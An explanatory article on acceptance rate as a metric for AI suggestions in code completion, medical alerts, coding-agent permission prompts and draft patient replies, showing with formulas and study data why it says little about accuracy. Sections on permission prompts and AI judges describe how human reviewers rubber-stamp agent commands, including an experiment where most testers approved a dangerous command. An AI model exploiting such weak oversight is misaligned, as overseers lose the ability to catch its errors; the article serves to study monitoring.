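# Acceptance rate as a monitoring metric for AI suggestions: what it measures, how it drifts, and why it can mislead about accuracy

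## What is an acceptance rate, and how is it counted?

Many AI systems propose something, such as a line of code, a diagnosis or a command to run, and let a person accept or reject it. The acceptance rate is the share of these proposals that people accept. It is very easy to log, and organisations that run these systems often monitor it as a sign of how well the systems work.

In German breast screening, for example, some radiologists read mammograms in a viewer with an AI "safety net". The radiologist first reads the images without help. If the radiologist calls them unsuspicious but the software rates them highly suspicious, an alert appears with the suspect region marked, and the radiologist accepts or rejects it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 260,739 women whose images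 at least one radiologist read with this viewer. The software flagged 3,959 examinations and showed an alert for 2,233 of them; in the rest, the radiologist had presumably already seen something suspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts, which led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 cancer diagnoses.

Each alert is a suggestion, meaning one output that a person can accept, change, reject or ignore, and the radiologist is its reviewer. The acceptance rate (A) is the number of accepted suggestions divided by the number shown over a stated period. Here, radiologists accepted 1,077 of 2,233 suggestions, or 48%. An override is a reviewer's decision against a suggestion, and the radiologists made 1,156 of these.

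Accuracy (p) is the share of suggestions that are correct by a standard independent of the reviewer's decision. This standard is usually called ground truth, and for a mammogram it is the diagnosis after further tests. Of the accepted alerts, 19% ended in a diagnosis of cancer. The study's tally of alerts has no matching figure for the overridden ones, so p is unknown, and knowing that A is 48% does not help to find it. The 48% also does not show how useful the alerts were. Cancer was found in 38% of the recalls that followed an accepted alert, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the same group of women.

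Independence is the hardest part of the definition to meet. In 102,059 online doctor's visits, clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time and its top-ranked one 60.9% of the time. The systematic review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* rightly treats these figures as agreement rather than accuracy, because the clinicians had seen the list before they chose. In programming, a more independent standard is sometimes possible. In *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale*, Murali, Maddila and colleagues (2023) hid lines in 20,000 existing source files at Meta and had a model fill them in. The model reproduced the hidden line exactly 40% to 58% of the time, depending on the programming language. This measure doesn't depend on a reviewer's judgment, but it is strict, since a different line may work just as well.

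### Three settings

Code completion tools offer suggestions without being asked. A suggestion appears as grey text after the cursor, and the programmer accepts it by pressing Tab or rejects it by continuing to type. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) reports an acceptance rate of 27% for GitHub Copilot, a widely used completion tool. Meta's tool had a rate of 22% over 4.5 million suggestions, and *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports 31% for editors made by JetBrains. Users can be content with a tool even when they reject more than two-thirds of its suggestions. For example, fewer than 1% of Meta's engineers switched theirs off.

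Doctors have to make a diagnosis whether or not they receive advice. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, had thirteen clinicians diagnose 100 images of the middle ear, then diagnose them again three months later while seeing a model's prediction. The first diagnosis differed from the model's in 499 of the 1,300 assessments, and in 395 of those, or 79%, the second diagnosis matched it. Some of these diagnoses might have changed without advice, given the three-month gap. The choice of which cases to count matters more. Agreement across all 1,300 assessments would have been 92% if the clinicians had kept every first diagnosis that matched the model's.

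*Knowing About Knowing* (2023), like other experiments on advice-taking, distinguishes two kinds of acceptance rate. It defines the agreement fraction as the share of all decisions that match the system's advice, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the system's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, notes that neither captures whether the advice was correct.

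The remaining setting is the permission prompt, where an AI agent working on someone's computer waits for approval before it runs a command. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Much of the gap between 27% and 97% comes from what happens when the reviewer does nothing. In code completion, doing nothing is a rejection, and the Copilot users saw about 23 suggestions per active hour, many of them when they already knew what they wanted to type. At a permission prompt, doing nothing halts a job the reviewer asked for, and most of the commands are routine steps towards it. In diagnosis, rates can be high for a different reason. The clinician and the model answer the same question, so if both are competent they will often agree without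 either influencing the other. Such agreement doesn't raise the rate when a system gives advice only where it disagrees, as the mammography alert does, and as hospital software does when it warns about a prescription the doctor has just entered. A rate of 30% is therefore ordinary for code completion, but for permission prompts it would mean that the agent mostly asks to do things its users don't want.

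### Counting rules

Even within one setting, the acceptance rate depends on decisions that whoever wrote the logging code may have made without much thought. For example, a hypothetical tool generates 300 suggestions and shows 100 of them. Programmers accept 30, but soon delete 5 of those and edit another 10. They dismiss 10 of the remaining 70 with the Escape key and type past the other 60.

| What counts | Calculation | Rate |
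|---|---|---|
| Accepted, out of shown | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| Accepted and not soon deleted, out of shown | 25 / 100 | 25% |
| Accepted and kept unchanged, out of shown | 15 / 100 | 15% |
| Accepted, out of explicit decisions | 30 / 40 | 75% |
| Accepted, out of generated | 30 / 300 | 10% |

Acceptance rates for real tools vary just as widely with the denominator. During the four weeks that Ziegler and colleagues studied, the average Copilot user had 13,085 moments at which the editor judged a completion appropriate, saw 1,872 suggestions and accepted 504. The user therefore accepted 27% of the suggestions shown, but under 4% of those that could have been shown. At JetBrains, about 31% of generated completions reach the screen and 31% of those are accepted, so roughly one generated completion in ten ends up in the code. The definition of "shown" also affects the rate. Meta counted only suggestions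 that stayed on screen for at least 750 milliseconds, which excludes those that flash past a fast typist and so raises the rate. The method of averaging matters a little too. The pooled Copilot rate is 27%, while the median user accepted 24%.

Suggestions that the programmer neither accepts nor explicitly rejects are harder to classify. De Moor and colleagues report a separate cancel rate, which counts a suggestion as cancelled if the programmer presses Escape, clicks the mouse or moves the cursor. They don't count typing on, because they reason that an explicit dismissal is more likely to mean annoyance. An acceptance rate alone does not distinguish programmers who were annoyed by a suggestion from those who were just busy.

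The average Copilot user accepted 504 suggestions. Ten minutes later, 241 of them were unchanged, and 382 had at most modest edits. The unchanged suggestions were 13% of those shown, half the headline acceptance rate. But a programmer may gladly accept a suggestion as a template to rework, so it would be a mistake to treat the 13% as the true rate.

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined 382 drug alerts from the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul. The log listed 182 as accepted, because the doctor had changed the order, and 200 as overridden. The researchers then read the patients' records and counted an alert as overridden if the same prescription came back within 48 hours. Overrides rose from 200 (52%) to 355 (93%). The researchers had picked the alerts from the 20 most often overridden types, so neither percentage describes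 the hospital as a whole. But both counts covered the same alerts and the same doctors, so the increase came from the change in the counting rule.

Counting by suggestion also gives a closing bracket the same weight as a whole function. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025) reports that developers at ZoomInfo accepted 33% of Copilot's suggestions but 20% of the suggested lines, so longer suggestions were apparently accepted less often there. At Meta, by contrast, multi-line suggestions made up 16% of those displayed and 42% of all accepted characters, according to *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (2024). JetBrains mainly measures the ratio of completed code, which is the share of all characters written that came from the tool. The comparable share at Meta was 8%, alongside an acceptance rate of 22%. GitHub's *The road to better completions* acknowledges that focusing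 heavily on acceptance can favour short and simple suggestions, and the company now also tracks how many accepted characters stay in the code.

Finally, the rate depends on which actions count as acceptance. In GitHub's current reference for Copilot's usage figures, clicking the Copy button counts as an acceptance, but selecting the same code and pressing Ctrl+C does not. One question to the chat assistant can produce several blocks of code, each counted separately, and edits that an agent makes directly in a file are excluded from the suggestion figures. Permission logs can also include acceptances that nobody reviewed at the time. Anthropic's monitoring guide for Claude Code lists a source for every decision, and the source can be a standing rule in the user's settings. A rate that includes acceptances from such rules overstates how much reviewing took place.

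### Where the metric came from

One of the two lines of work that arrived at this fraction studied hospital software that warned doctors about doses and drug interactions as they typed in orders. Researchers measured the override rate, which is one minus the acceptance rate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) systematically reviewed this research. Published override rates run as high as 96%.

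The other approach came from web advertising, where the click-through rate is the share of displayed adverts that people click. When Microsoft tried out an early neural completion tool, its developers knew of no comparable product and found it hard to choose a measure. *IntelliCode Compose* (2020) adopted the click-through rate, defined as accepted completions divided by displayed ones, and reported a rate of 10%. It also reported a surfacing rate of 9.2%, the share of typed characters after which a completion appeared. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues called the same fraction the acceptance rate in a study of which usage figures best track programmers' own sense of their productivity.

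Acceptance rate is appealing because it is available as soon as a reviewer presses a key, and nobody has to pay an expert to label suggestions as correct or wrong. In LeadDev's *The rise – and looming fall – of acceptance rate* (2025), Yonatan Arbel of the software company JFrog calls it easy to instrument and adds that in the early days of adoption any signal is better than none. Sabrina Farmer of GitLab values it as a common measure for comparing rival tools, which is optimistic given the differences in how it is counted. GitHub tells companies trying out Copilot that the rate reflects relevance and trust. In *AI acceptance rate*, DX, a firm that measures developers' productivity, is more critical. It compares the metric to counting lines of code and says teams rely on it because it is already on the dashboard.

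### What the log leaves out

Every decision on a suggestion falls into one of four cells, depending on what the reviewer did and whether the suggestion was correct. The cell names below come from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice. The numbers come from Park and colleagues, whose panel of a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judged whether each drug alert suited the patient. Six alerts are missing because the panel could not assess the doctor's response.

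| | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Correct adherence: 13 | Detrimental adherence: 8 | 21 |
| Rejected | Detrimental override: 15 | Corrective override: 340 | 355 |
| Total | 28 | 348 | 376 |

The columns give two rates. The right-acceptance rate, h, is the share of correct suggestions that reviewers accept, here 13 of 28, or 46%. The wrong-acceptance rate, f, is the share of wrong suggestions that they accept, here 8 of 348, or 2%. The difference h − f is the reviewers' discrimination. These doctors overrode nearly all the alerts and were mostly right to, since 93% of the alerts did not fit the patient. The panel's verdicts are open to argument, because its members agreed only moderately on whether an alert was appropriate and less on whether the doctor had responded well.

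Filling in the four cells required a review of patients' records. A log holds only the totals at the right-hand edge. For example, according to Anthropic's documentation, its desktop agent Cowork records a permission decision with the tool's name, the time, "accept" or "reject", and the source of the decision. Another entry records whether the tool then ran without an error, but a command can do so and still be the wrong one. If such a log shows 30 acceptances and 70 rejections, the reviewer may have accepted every correct suggestion and rejected every wrong one, or done the reverse.

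## What can the rate say about accuracy?

The acceptance rate mixes two rates that the log doesn't separate. Suppose that reviewers see N suggestions and that a share p of them is correct. Reviewers accept a share h of the correct ones, which makes p·h·N acceptances. They also accept a share f of the (1 − p)·N wrong ones, which adds another (1 − p)·f·N. Dividing the total by N gives the acceptance rate:

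A = p·h + (1 − p)·f

The acceptance rate equals the accuracy times the right-acceptance rate, plus the share of wrong suggestions times the wrong-acceptance rate. For the drug alerts Park and colleagues examined, the formula gives 5.6%, which matches the 21 accepted alerts out of 376.

### One number, three unknowns

Since a log supplies only A, very different systems can have the same acceptance rate, as these hypothetical ones do.

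| Accuracy (p) | Right-acceptance rate (h) | Wrong-acceptance rate (f) | Acceptance rate (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.4% | 100% | 0% | 97.4% |
| 95% | 98% | 86.4% | 97.4% |
| 80% | 99% | 91.1% | 97.4% |
| 50% | 100% | 94.8% | 97.4% |

In the first row, the reviewers make no mistakes, so the acceptance rate equals the accuracy. In the last row, half of all suggestions are wrong and the reviewers accept nearly all of the wrong ones.

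The acceptance rate equals accuracy at every level of accuracy only if reviewers are perfect (h = 1 and f = 0). Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the same condition for AI judges, which are language models that grade another model's answers. The share of answers such a judge marks correct follows the same formula as the acceptance rate.

With imperfect reviewers, the two figures can still coincide if the reviewers accept as many wrong suggestions as they reject correct ones. This nearly happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI system designed to be right 75% of the time. One group saw only the system's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical data, each with an explanation. The second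 group accepted 74.1% of the advice, almost exactly the system's accuracy. But they accepted 65% of the wrong advice and rejected 23% of the correct advice, and the two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled out. The group with only the overall verdict accepted 64.9%, although the system was just as accurate.

The acceptance rate isn't a reliable upper or lower bound on accuracy. Reviewers reject some correct suggestions, which pushes the rate below accuracy, and accept some wrong ones, which pushes it above.

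### How far the rate moves when accuracy changes

Even if the level of the rate is hard to interpret, a team might hope that a fall in accuracy would at least show up as a fall in acceptance. Rearranging the formula shows how large that fall would be:

A = f + p·(h − f)

If h and f stay the same, a change in accuracy changes the acceptance rate by (h − f) times that amount. When reviewers accept correct and incorrect suggestions at similar rates, h − f is small, so the acceptance rate hardly responds to accuracy.

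The following example assumes h = 0.98, which puts the acceptance rate close to the 97% observed for permission prompts in Claude Code. It uses f = 0.864 because 86.4% of testers in an Anthropic experiment approved a dangerous command, though f may be different for more ordinary errors. Each column describes 10,000 suggestions.

| | Accuracy 95% | Accuracy 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 9,310 | 8,330 |
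| Correct and rejected | 190 | 170 |
| Wrong and accepted | 432 | 1,296 |
| Wrong and rejected | 68 | 204 |
| Acceptance rate | 97.4% | 96.3% |

The number of wrong suggestions triples, and so does the number that reviewers accept. But the acceptance rate falls by only 1.2 percentage points, because accuracy has fallen by 10 points and h − f is 0.116. For a team that logs 500 decisions a week, a difference this small between two weeks could easily be chance. The override rate is slightly more informative, rising from 2.6% to 3.7%, but that 45% increase is still much smaller than the tripling of errors. If f stayed at 0.864, a system that was always wrong would have an acceptance rate of 86.4%, though reviewers would presumably notice long before accuracy fell that far.

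Discrimination can be this weak outside permission prompts too. In the used-car experiment, h − f was 0.12 for people who saw only the overall verdict and 0.13 for those who saw the fullest display. The fuller display raised acceptance by 9 points without helping people tell good advice from bad. With discrimination of 0.12, accuracy would have to rise by about 75 points to raise the rate as much.

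Discrimination can be much better, though, and the acceptance rate may then be lower. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) had students write a short proposal for a data analysis and then gave each of them eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were sound, and four had deliberate flaws, such as a made-up theory with fictitious references. Students who didn't have to explain their decisions accepted 81% of the sound suggestions and 65% of the flawed ones. Students who had to write a reason for each decision accepted 86% and 41%. Discrimination was therefore 0.16 in the first group and 0.45 in the second, so a 10-point fall in accuracy would lower acceptance by 1.6 points in the first and 4.5 points in the second. The overall acceptance rates were 73% and about 64%. Someone comparing only these rates would have concluded that the second group had received worse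 suggestions, although both groups had received the same mix and the second had judged it better.

All this assumes that h and f stay constant while accuracy changes. If f rises at the same time, for instance because the new errors look more plausible, acceptance can go up while accuracy goes down. Suppose that h is still 0.98, accuracy again falls from 95% to 85%, and f rises from 0.50 to 0.95. The acceptance rate before the change is

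0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 95.6%

and afterwards it is

0.85 × 0.98 + 0.15 × 0.95 = 97.6%

If f had stayed at 0.50, the fall in accuracy would have lowered acceptance to 90.8%, and most teams would have noticed. The rise in f adds almost 7 points, which more than offsets the drop. Reviewers now accept 1,425 wrong suggestions out of every 10,000 instead of 250, and a dashboard would show the change as a 2-point improvement.

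### Working backwards from the rate

If a team knows h and f, it can solve the formula for accuracy:

p = (A − f) / (h − f)

In the main example, an acceptance rate of 96.26% gives (0.9626 − 0.864) / (0.98 − 0.864), or 85%, which matches the true accuracy. To estimate h and f, the team needs a sample of suggestions that someone has judged independently of the reviewers.

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) addresses the same problem in medical screening. A screening test misses some people who have a disease and gives a positive result for some who don't, so the share of positive results is a bad estimate of how common the disease is. A correct suggestion corresponds to having the disease, and an acceptance corresponds to a positive result. The test's sensitivity, the share of ill people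 who test positive, is h. Its specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative, is 1 − f. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same estimator to accuracy figures from AI judges.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) work through a medical example in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. A separate validation study had estimated the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%. Correcting for these error rates gives a prevalence of 2.4%, so more than half of the positive results were probably false. But the standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself. Most of this uncertainty arises because the validation study included only 32 women without HIV,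 too few to estimate the specificity precisely.

The correction becomes less reliable as h and f get closer together, because it divides by the difference between them. If they are equal, reviewers are just as likely to accept a wrong suggestion as a correct one, and the rate contains no information about accuracy. Park and colleagues' alerts come close to this when the hospital's log, rather than the patients' records, determines what counts as accepted. Doctors accepted 14 of the 28 correct alerts and 168 of the 354 wrong ones according to the log, so h was 50% and f was 47%. A one-point change in the acceptance rate would then move the estimated accuracy by 39 points.

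Small errors still matter in the main example, though it is less extreme. Suppose the acceptance rate is 97.4% and the team believes that h is 0.99 when it is really 0.98. The estimate is then 87% instead of 95%. If the team believes that h is 0.97, the estimate is 104%. This impossible result at least shows that something is wrong, since the acceptance rate should lie between f and h. Edwards and colleagues explain that it can happen when the values of h and f are mistaken or don't apply to the population. Chance variation can also push the observed rate outside the range.

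According to the variance formula that Edwards and colleagues give, the team's accuracy estimate from 10,000 logged decisions would have a standard error of 1.4 points if h and f were known exactly. If the team instead estimated h and f from 500 correct and 500 wrong suggestions, the standard error would be 5.3 points. Almost all of the increase comes from uncertainty in h, because most suggestions in this example are correct. Even after judging those 1,000 suggestions, the team could not reliably tell an accuracy of 95% from one of 85%.

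The values of h and f also have to apply to the suggestions that reviewers are seeing now. This is a serious problem for monitoring, since teams often want to know about accuracy because the model has changed, and a new model's errors may be easier or harder to spot. Fiedler describes an AI judge, grading answers to biology questions, whose h − f was 0.38 for one model's answers but only 0.09 for another's. Reusing one model's values for both can reverse a comparison, and in one case the correction made the better model look worse, with apparent confidence. In Fiedler's simulations, when the judge's h − f differed enough between the two models, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one.

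No correction helps when the reviewers' decisions don't vary. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges that look for faults in the work of transaction agents, describes a case in which the judge flagged nothing, and concludes that a flag rate near zero is uninformative about the true rate of faults. Similarly, if a reviewer approves every prompt, the acceptance rate is 100%, which could mean that every suggestion was correct or that nobody was reading them.

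### What the rejections contain

Counting each rejection as a system error is also a poor way to measure accuracy. In the main example at 95% accuracy, reviewers reject 258 of 10,000 suggestions, but only 68 of these (26%) are wrong and the other 190 are correct. A team that counted rejections as errors would report 258 errors when there were 500, and would have found only 68 of the 500.

The general formula for the share of rejections that are wrong is

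(1 − p)(1 − f) / [(1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − h)]

The numerator is the share of all suggestions that are wrong and rejected, and the denominator is the share rejected for any reason. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the same expression for the share of negative test results that are truly negative. The share of rejections that are wrong suggestions depends on the system's accuracy as well as on the reviewers, so an override is weaker evidence that a particular suggestion was wrong when the system is more accurate. In the main example, 55% of rejections are wrong suggestions when accuracy falls to 85%, although the reviewers behave exactly as before.

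The share of overrides that are justified varies widely. In the used-car experiment, participants overrode 30.5% of the advice, and about two-thirds of these overrides were against correct advice. For drug alerts, Poly and colleagues found that the share of overrides that were appropriate ranged from 29% to 100% across studies. Two hospitals with the same override rate could therefore have different problems, with doctors at one sensibly dismissing irrelevant warnings and doctors at the other ignoring warnings they need.

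Reviewers may reject a wrong suggestion without noticing what is wrong with it. In the written reasons that Tao and colleagues collected, students who rejected a suggestion that drew a false conclusion from possible results usually identified the faulty logic. But when students rejected an irrelevant data source or an unsuitable structure, they often wrote only that the change was unnecessary, and some gave the same short answer for every flawed suggestion. Some of these students may have seen the flaw without describing it, but others probably just didn't want the change.

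### Correct is not the same as wanted

Reviewers usually consider whether they want a suggestion as well as whether it is correct, and a correct suggestion may be unneeded, trivial or too late. For example, a completion that finishes a line the programmer has already half typed can be correct and still save no time.

A code completion tool can have a 30% acceptance rate even when most of its suggestions are correct. Suppose that 80% of its suggestions are correct and that programmers accept 36% of the correct ones and 6% of the wrong ones. The acceptance rate is then 30%, and almost three-quarters of the rejected suggestions are correct. The 36% mostly reflects how often programmers want help, whereas a doctor's low acceptance of correct diagnoses would reflect poor judgment.

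*A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) similarly distinguishes two reasons for rejecting a completion, which can overlap. The model may be unable to produce a good one, or the user may not want to see one. The paper also notes that a rejected completion can be useful. For example, one with the right function but the wrong arguments may remind the programmer of a name they had forgotten.

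Whether people want a suggestion also depends on when it appears. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) followed developers for five days while an assistant offered unprompted improvements to their code. They took up 52% of the offers that appeared when they committed changes, a natural stopping point, but only 31% of those that appeared just after they declined an AI edit. The second figure rests on 39 offers, and the two situations may have differed in other ways, so the gap is only a rough indication of how much timing matters.

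Code review provides better evidence about why suggestions are rejected, because developers often explain their reasons. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of 88,011 code suggestions from AI reviewers. Of 383 suggestions that developers had replied to but not adopted, only 28.7% were incorrect. In 24.0% of cases someone applied a different fix, which suggests that the AI had often found a real problem. Another 16.4% were unnecessary or already dealt with, and in 10.2% the developer preferred a different implementation or style. These percentages may not hold for suggestions that developers ignored without replying.

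The same is true of fixes that AI agents write and submit for approval. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that relevance problems, rather than technical faults, were the most common reason for rejection. In 5.9% of cases, another change had superseded the agent's.

Acceptance is similarly ambiguous, because a developer may apply an edit, or close the discussion about it, without fixing the underlying problem. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) argues that applying an edit, closing the discussion and fixing the problem are distinct outcomes, and that adoption rates need separate validation before anyone treats them as evidence of repair.

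A team that wants to measure accuracy must therefore define "correct", and the definition can change the result considerably. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, an AI tool that reviews proposed code changes, and the developers' replies. Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments. The researchers checked a language model against labels they had assigned by hand, then used it to sort the rejections by reason.

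| Reason for rejection | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| The problem didn't exist | 43.3% |
| The developer had chosen the weaker solution on purpose | 23.7% |
| The developer preferred another style | 18.3% |
| The suggestion was outside the scope of the change | 10.0% |
| Someone had already dealt with the matter | 4.7% |

In one case CodeRabbit recommended adding error handling to a function, and the developer replied that none was intended at the prototype stage. The advice was technically sound but of no use to that developer at that time. Of the comments that received a reply, 24% were wrong if only comments about non-existent problems count as errors. The figure rises to 33% if redundant or out-of-scope comments also count, and to 56% if every rejection does. These figures assume that the accepted and discussed comments were all correct, and they rely on the developers' own explanations,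 which may be mistaken. They also cover only 9% of CodeRabbit's comments, because the rest received no reply.

Over 25 months, the share of comments that developers accepted rose, and the mix of reasons for rejection changed. Among rejected comments, the share that were invalid fell by about 7.5 percentage points, and the share that were valid but unwanted rose by the same amount. Lin and colleagues infer that the tool was becoming technically better without getting much better at recognising what developers intended. If so, further gains in technical accuracy would do little to reduce rejections of valid but unwanted comments.

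## When does the rate track something worth knowing?

The acceptance rate is a reasonable guide to whether people find suggestions worth taking, although it is a poor measure of accuracy. In some settings, people mostly accept the right suggestions, and a high rate is then usually a sign that many of the suggestions are right.

### How productive programmers feel

The most direct evidence in the metric's favour comes from a 2022 study of GitHub Copilot by Ziegler and colleagues. Copilot was then a free preview built on a version of GPT-3, so it was much weaker than today's tools. The researchers emailed a survey to 17,420 users and matched 2,047 responses to four weeks of usage logs. Respondents rated their agreement with twelve statements about using Copilot, such as that they completed tasks faster or felt less frustrated. The researchers averaged the answers into one productivity score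 and looked for the usage figure that tracked it best.

Acceptance rate had the strongest correlation, at 0.24, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Counting the code that programmers kept gave a weaker correlation, even though it leaves out suggestions they accepted and then deleted. That correlation weakened the longer the researchers waited before checking whether the code was still there.

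| What happened to the suggestion | Average number per user | Correlation of its share of shown suggestions with the productivity score |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | 1,872 | – |
| Accepted | 504 | 0.24 |
| Unchanged after 30 seconds | 329 | 0.21 |
| Unchanged after 2 minutes | 289 | 0.21 |
| Unchanged after 5 minutes | 262 | 0.19 |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes | 241 | 0.17 |

The share of accepted suggestions that survived ten minutes unchanged had zero correlation with how productive programmers felt. This surprised Ziegler and colleagues, but they decided that it made sense because programmers also value suggestions as templates. If suggestions with modest edits also count as kept, though, the correlation after 30 seconds is 0.23, only slightly below the acceptance rate's.

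A correlation of 0.24 is also weak in absolute terms. Differences in acceptance rate account for about 6% of the variation in the scores, so the rate is little help in predicting any one programmer's score. The study doesn't establish that accepting suggestions makes people feel productive, because people who like a tool may both accept more from it and rate it more kindly. Ziegler and colleagues give the example of a faulty Tab key that accepts 80% of suggestions by accident, which would raise the rate without helping anyone.

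More importantly, the score measures perceived productivity, and nobody checked whether the accepted code was correct. De Moor and colleagues cite a trial with early-2025 tools in which experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. Later reports that pair the acceptance rate with a satisfaction score have the same weakness. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025) reports a satisfaction score of 72% and an acceptance rate of 33%, but one pair of averages can't show whether satisfaction and acceptance rise and fall together.

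Ziegler and colleagues think the rate is suitable for coarse monitoring and for comparing small changes to a model, but they advise against using it as the only measure of quality. Laura Tacho of DX told LeadDev that the rate matters less now that coding assistants have proved useful.

### When accepting is usually right

The ear study by Yi and colleagues is a better case for the metric because the researchers could check each decision against a diagnosis that two specialists agreed on. Clinicians adopted the model's prediction in 79.2% of the 499 cases where their first diagnosis differed from it. Their final diagnosis was correct in 95.9% of the cases where they accepted the prediction and in only 31.7% of those where they rejected it.

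The main reason is that the model was much more accurate than the clinicians. It was right on 95% of the images, whereas the three groups of clinicians were right on 54% to 79% without help. So when they disagreed, the model was right roughly 87% to 90% of the time. If clinicians had tossed a coin to decide whether to accept its prediction in these cases, about the same share of the predictions they accepted would have been correct. The clinicians' judgment accounts only for the increase from there to 95.9%.

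That judgment was still fairly good. The study doesn't report right- and wrong-acceptance rates, but its counts narrow the possible values. The clinicians accepted 379 correct predictions and 16 wrong ones. They rejected 104, of which between 33 and 49 were wrong. The exact number is uncertain because there were three possible diagnoses, so the clinician and the model could disagree and both be wrong. So h is between 84% and 87%, f is between 25% and 33%, and discrimination is between 0.52 and 0.63. If the model's accuracy in these disagreements fell by 10 points, and h and f stayed the same, the acceptance rate would fall by 5 or 6 points. In the permission-prompt example, where discrimination was 0.116, the same decline lowered the rate by 1.2 points.

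Across all 1,300 assessments, clinicians corrected 384 of their initial errors and made 46 new ones. In 33 of the 46, the clinician's first diagnosis had already matched the model's correct prediction, so following the model can't explain the change. Yi and colleagues attribute these cases to ordinary variation when someone reads the same image twice. The model's advice therefore caused at most 13 of the new errors. The three-month gap between the two readings may also explain some of the corrections.

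The results differed by seniority.

| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the model | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| Accuracy with the model | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |
| Initial disagreements with the model | 76 of 300 | 187 of 500 | 236 of 500 |
| Acceptance rate in disagreements | 65.8% | 84.0% | 79.7% |
| Correct after accepting | 96.0% | 96.8% | 95.2% |
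| Correct after rejecting | 42.3% | 46.7% | 16.7% |

All three groups saw the same predictions, so the 18-point spread in acceptance rates does not reflect differences in the model's overall accuracy. The professors' lower rate was partly justified. They disagreed with the model less often, and when they did, the model was right in 80% to 83% of cases, compared with 89% to 93% for junior residents. But the professors also rejected more than a fifth of the correct predictions, while senior residents rejected less than a tenth. This is probably why the senior residents were more accurate than the professors.

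Junior residents accepted predictions nearly as often as senior residents, but with worse judgment. When they rejected a prediction, they reached the correct diagnosis in only 8 of 48 cases. They also accepted between 36% and 53% of the wrong predictions, an estimate based on at most 25 cases. The acceptance rates alone, 84.0% and 79.7%, would not have suggested that the two groups differed much.

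The model alone was more accurate than any of the groups that used it, so each group would have done better on these images by accepting every prediction. That policy would be rash in a clinic. The researchers had discarded every image on which the two specialists disagreed, which probably removed the hardest cases, and Yi and colleagues say this may have made both the model and the clinicians look better than they are. The high acceptance rate was mostly appropriate because the model was accurate, which the researchers knew only because they had reference diagnoses.

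### Draft replies to patients

Acceptance is harder to define for a letter or a message, because a draft can be partly right and accepting it usually means opening it to edit. Hospitals have used language models since 2023 to draft replies to patients' online portal messages, and published acceptance rates range from 12% to 58%.

Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, followed 75 staff at a New York health system for ten months. The staff used 19.4% of the drafts, meaning that they clicked "Start with Draft" on that share of the drafts displayed, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. The system wrote a draft for every incoming message, but 80% of the messages received no reply at all. The low rate therefore doesn't show that four-fifths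 of the drafts were bad, because even a flawless draft is useless if the message needs no answer.

The 19.4% rate mostly reflects how well the drafts suited staff and their routines. Staff were more likely to use drafts that were short, readable and informative. Physicians preferred a concise, neutral style, while support staff liked a warmer one. Replies that started from a draft took a median of 331 seconds, versus 355 for those written from scratch, but the time staff spent reading drafts they didn't use offset some of that gain.

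During the study, the health system refined its prompts (the standing instructions that tell the model how to write), and use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20%. The drafts probably became more useful, since the increase followed a deliberate attempt to improve them. But no comparison group kept the old prompts, and staff also had months to get used to the tool.

At another hospital, the acceptance rate did not reflect an apparent improvement in the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises a trial in which physicians used 17.5% of drafts. After the hospital changed its prompts, physicians gave fewer "thumbs down" ratings but did not use the drafts more often. Use then reached 35.8% in a follow-up that added 17 nurses to the 27 physicians, so the rise may have had more to do with who was using the drafts than with their quality.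 Only 2.6% of the drafts went out with little or no editing.

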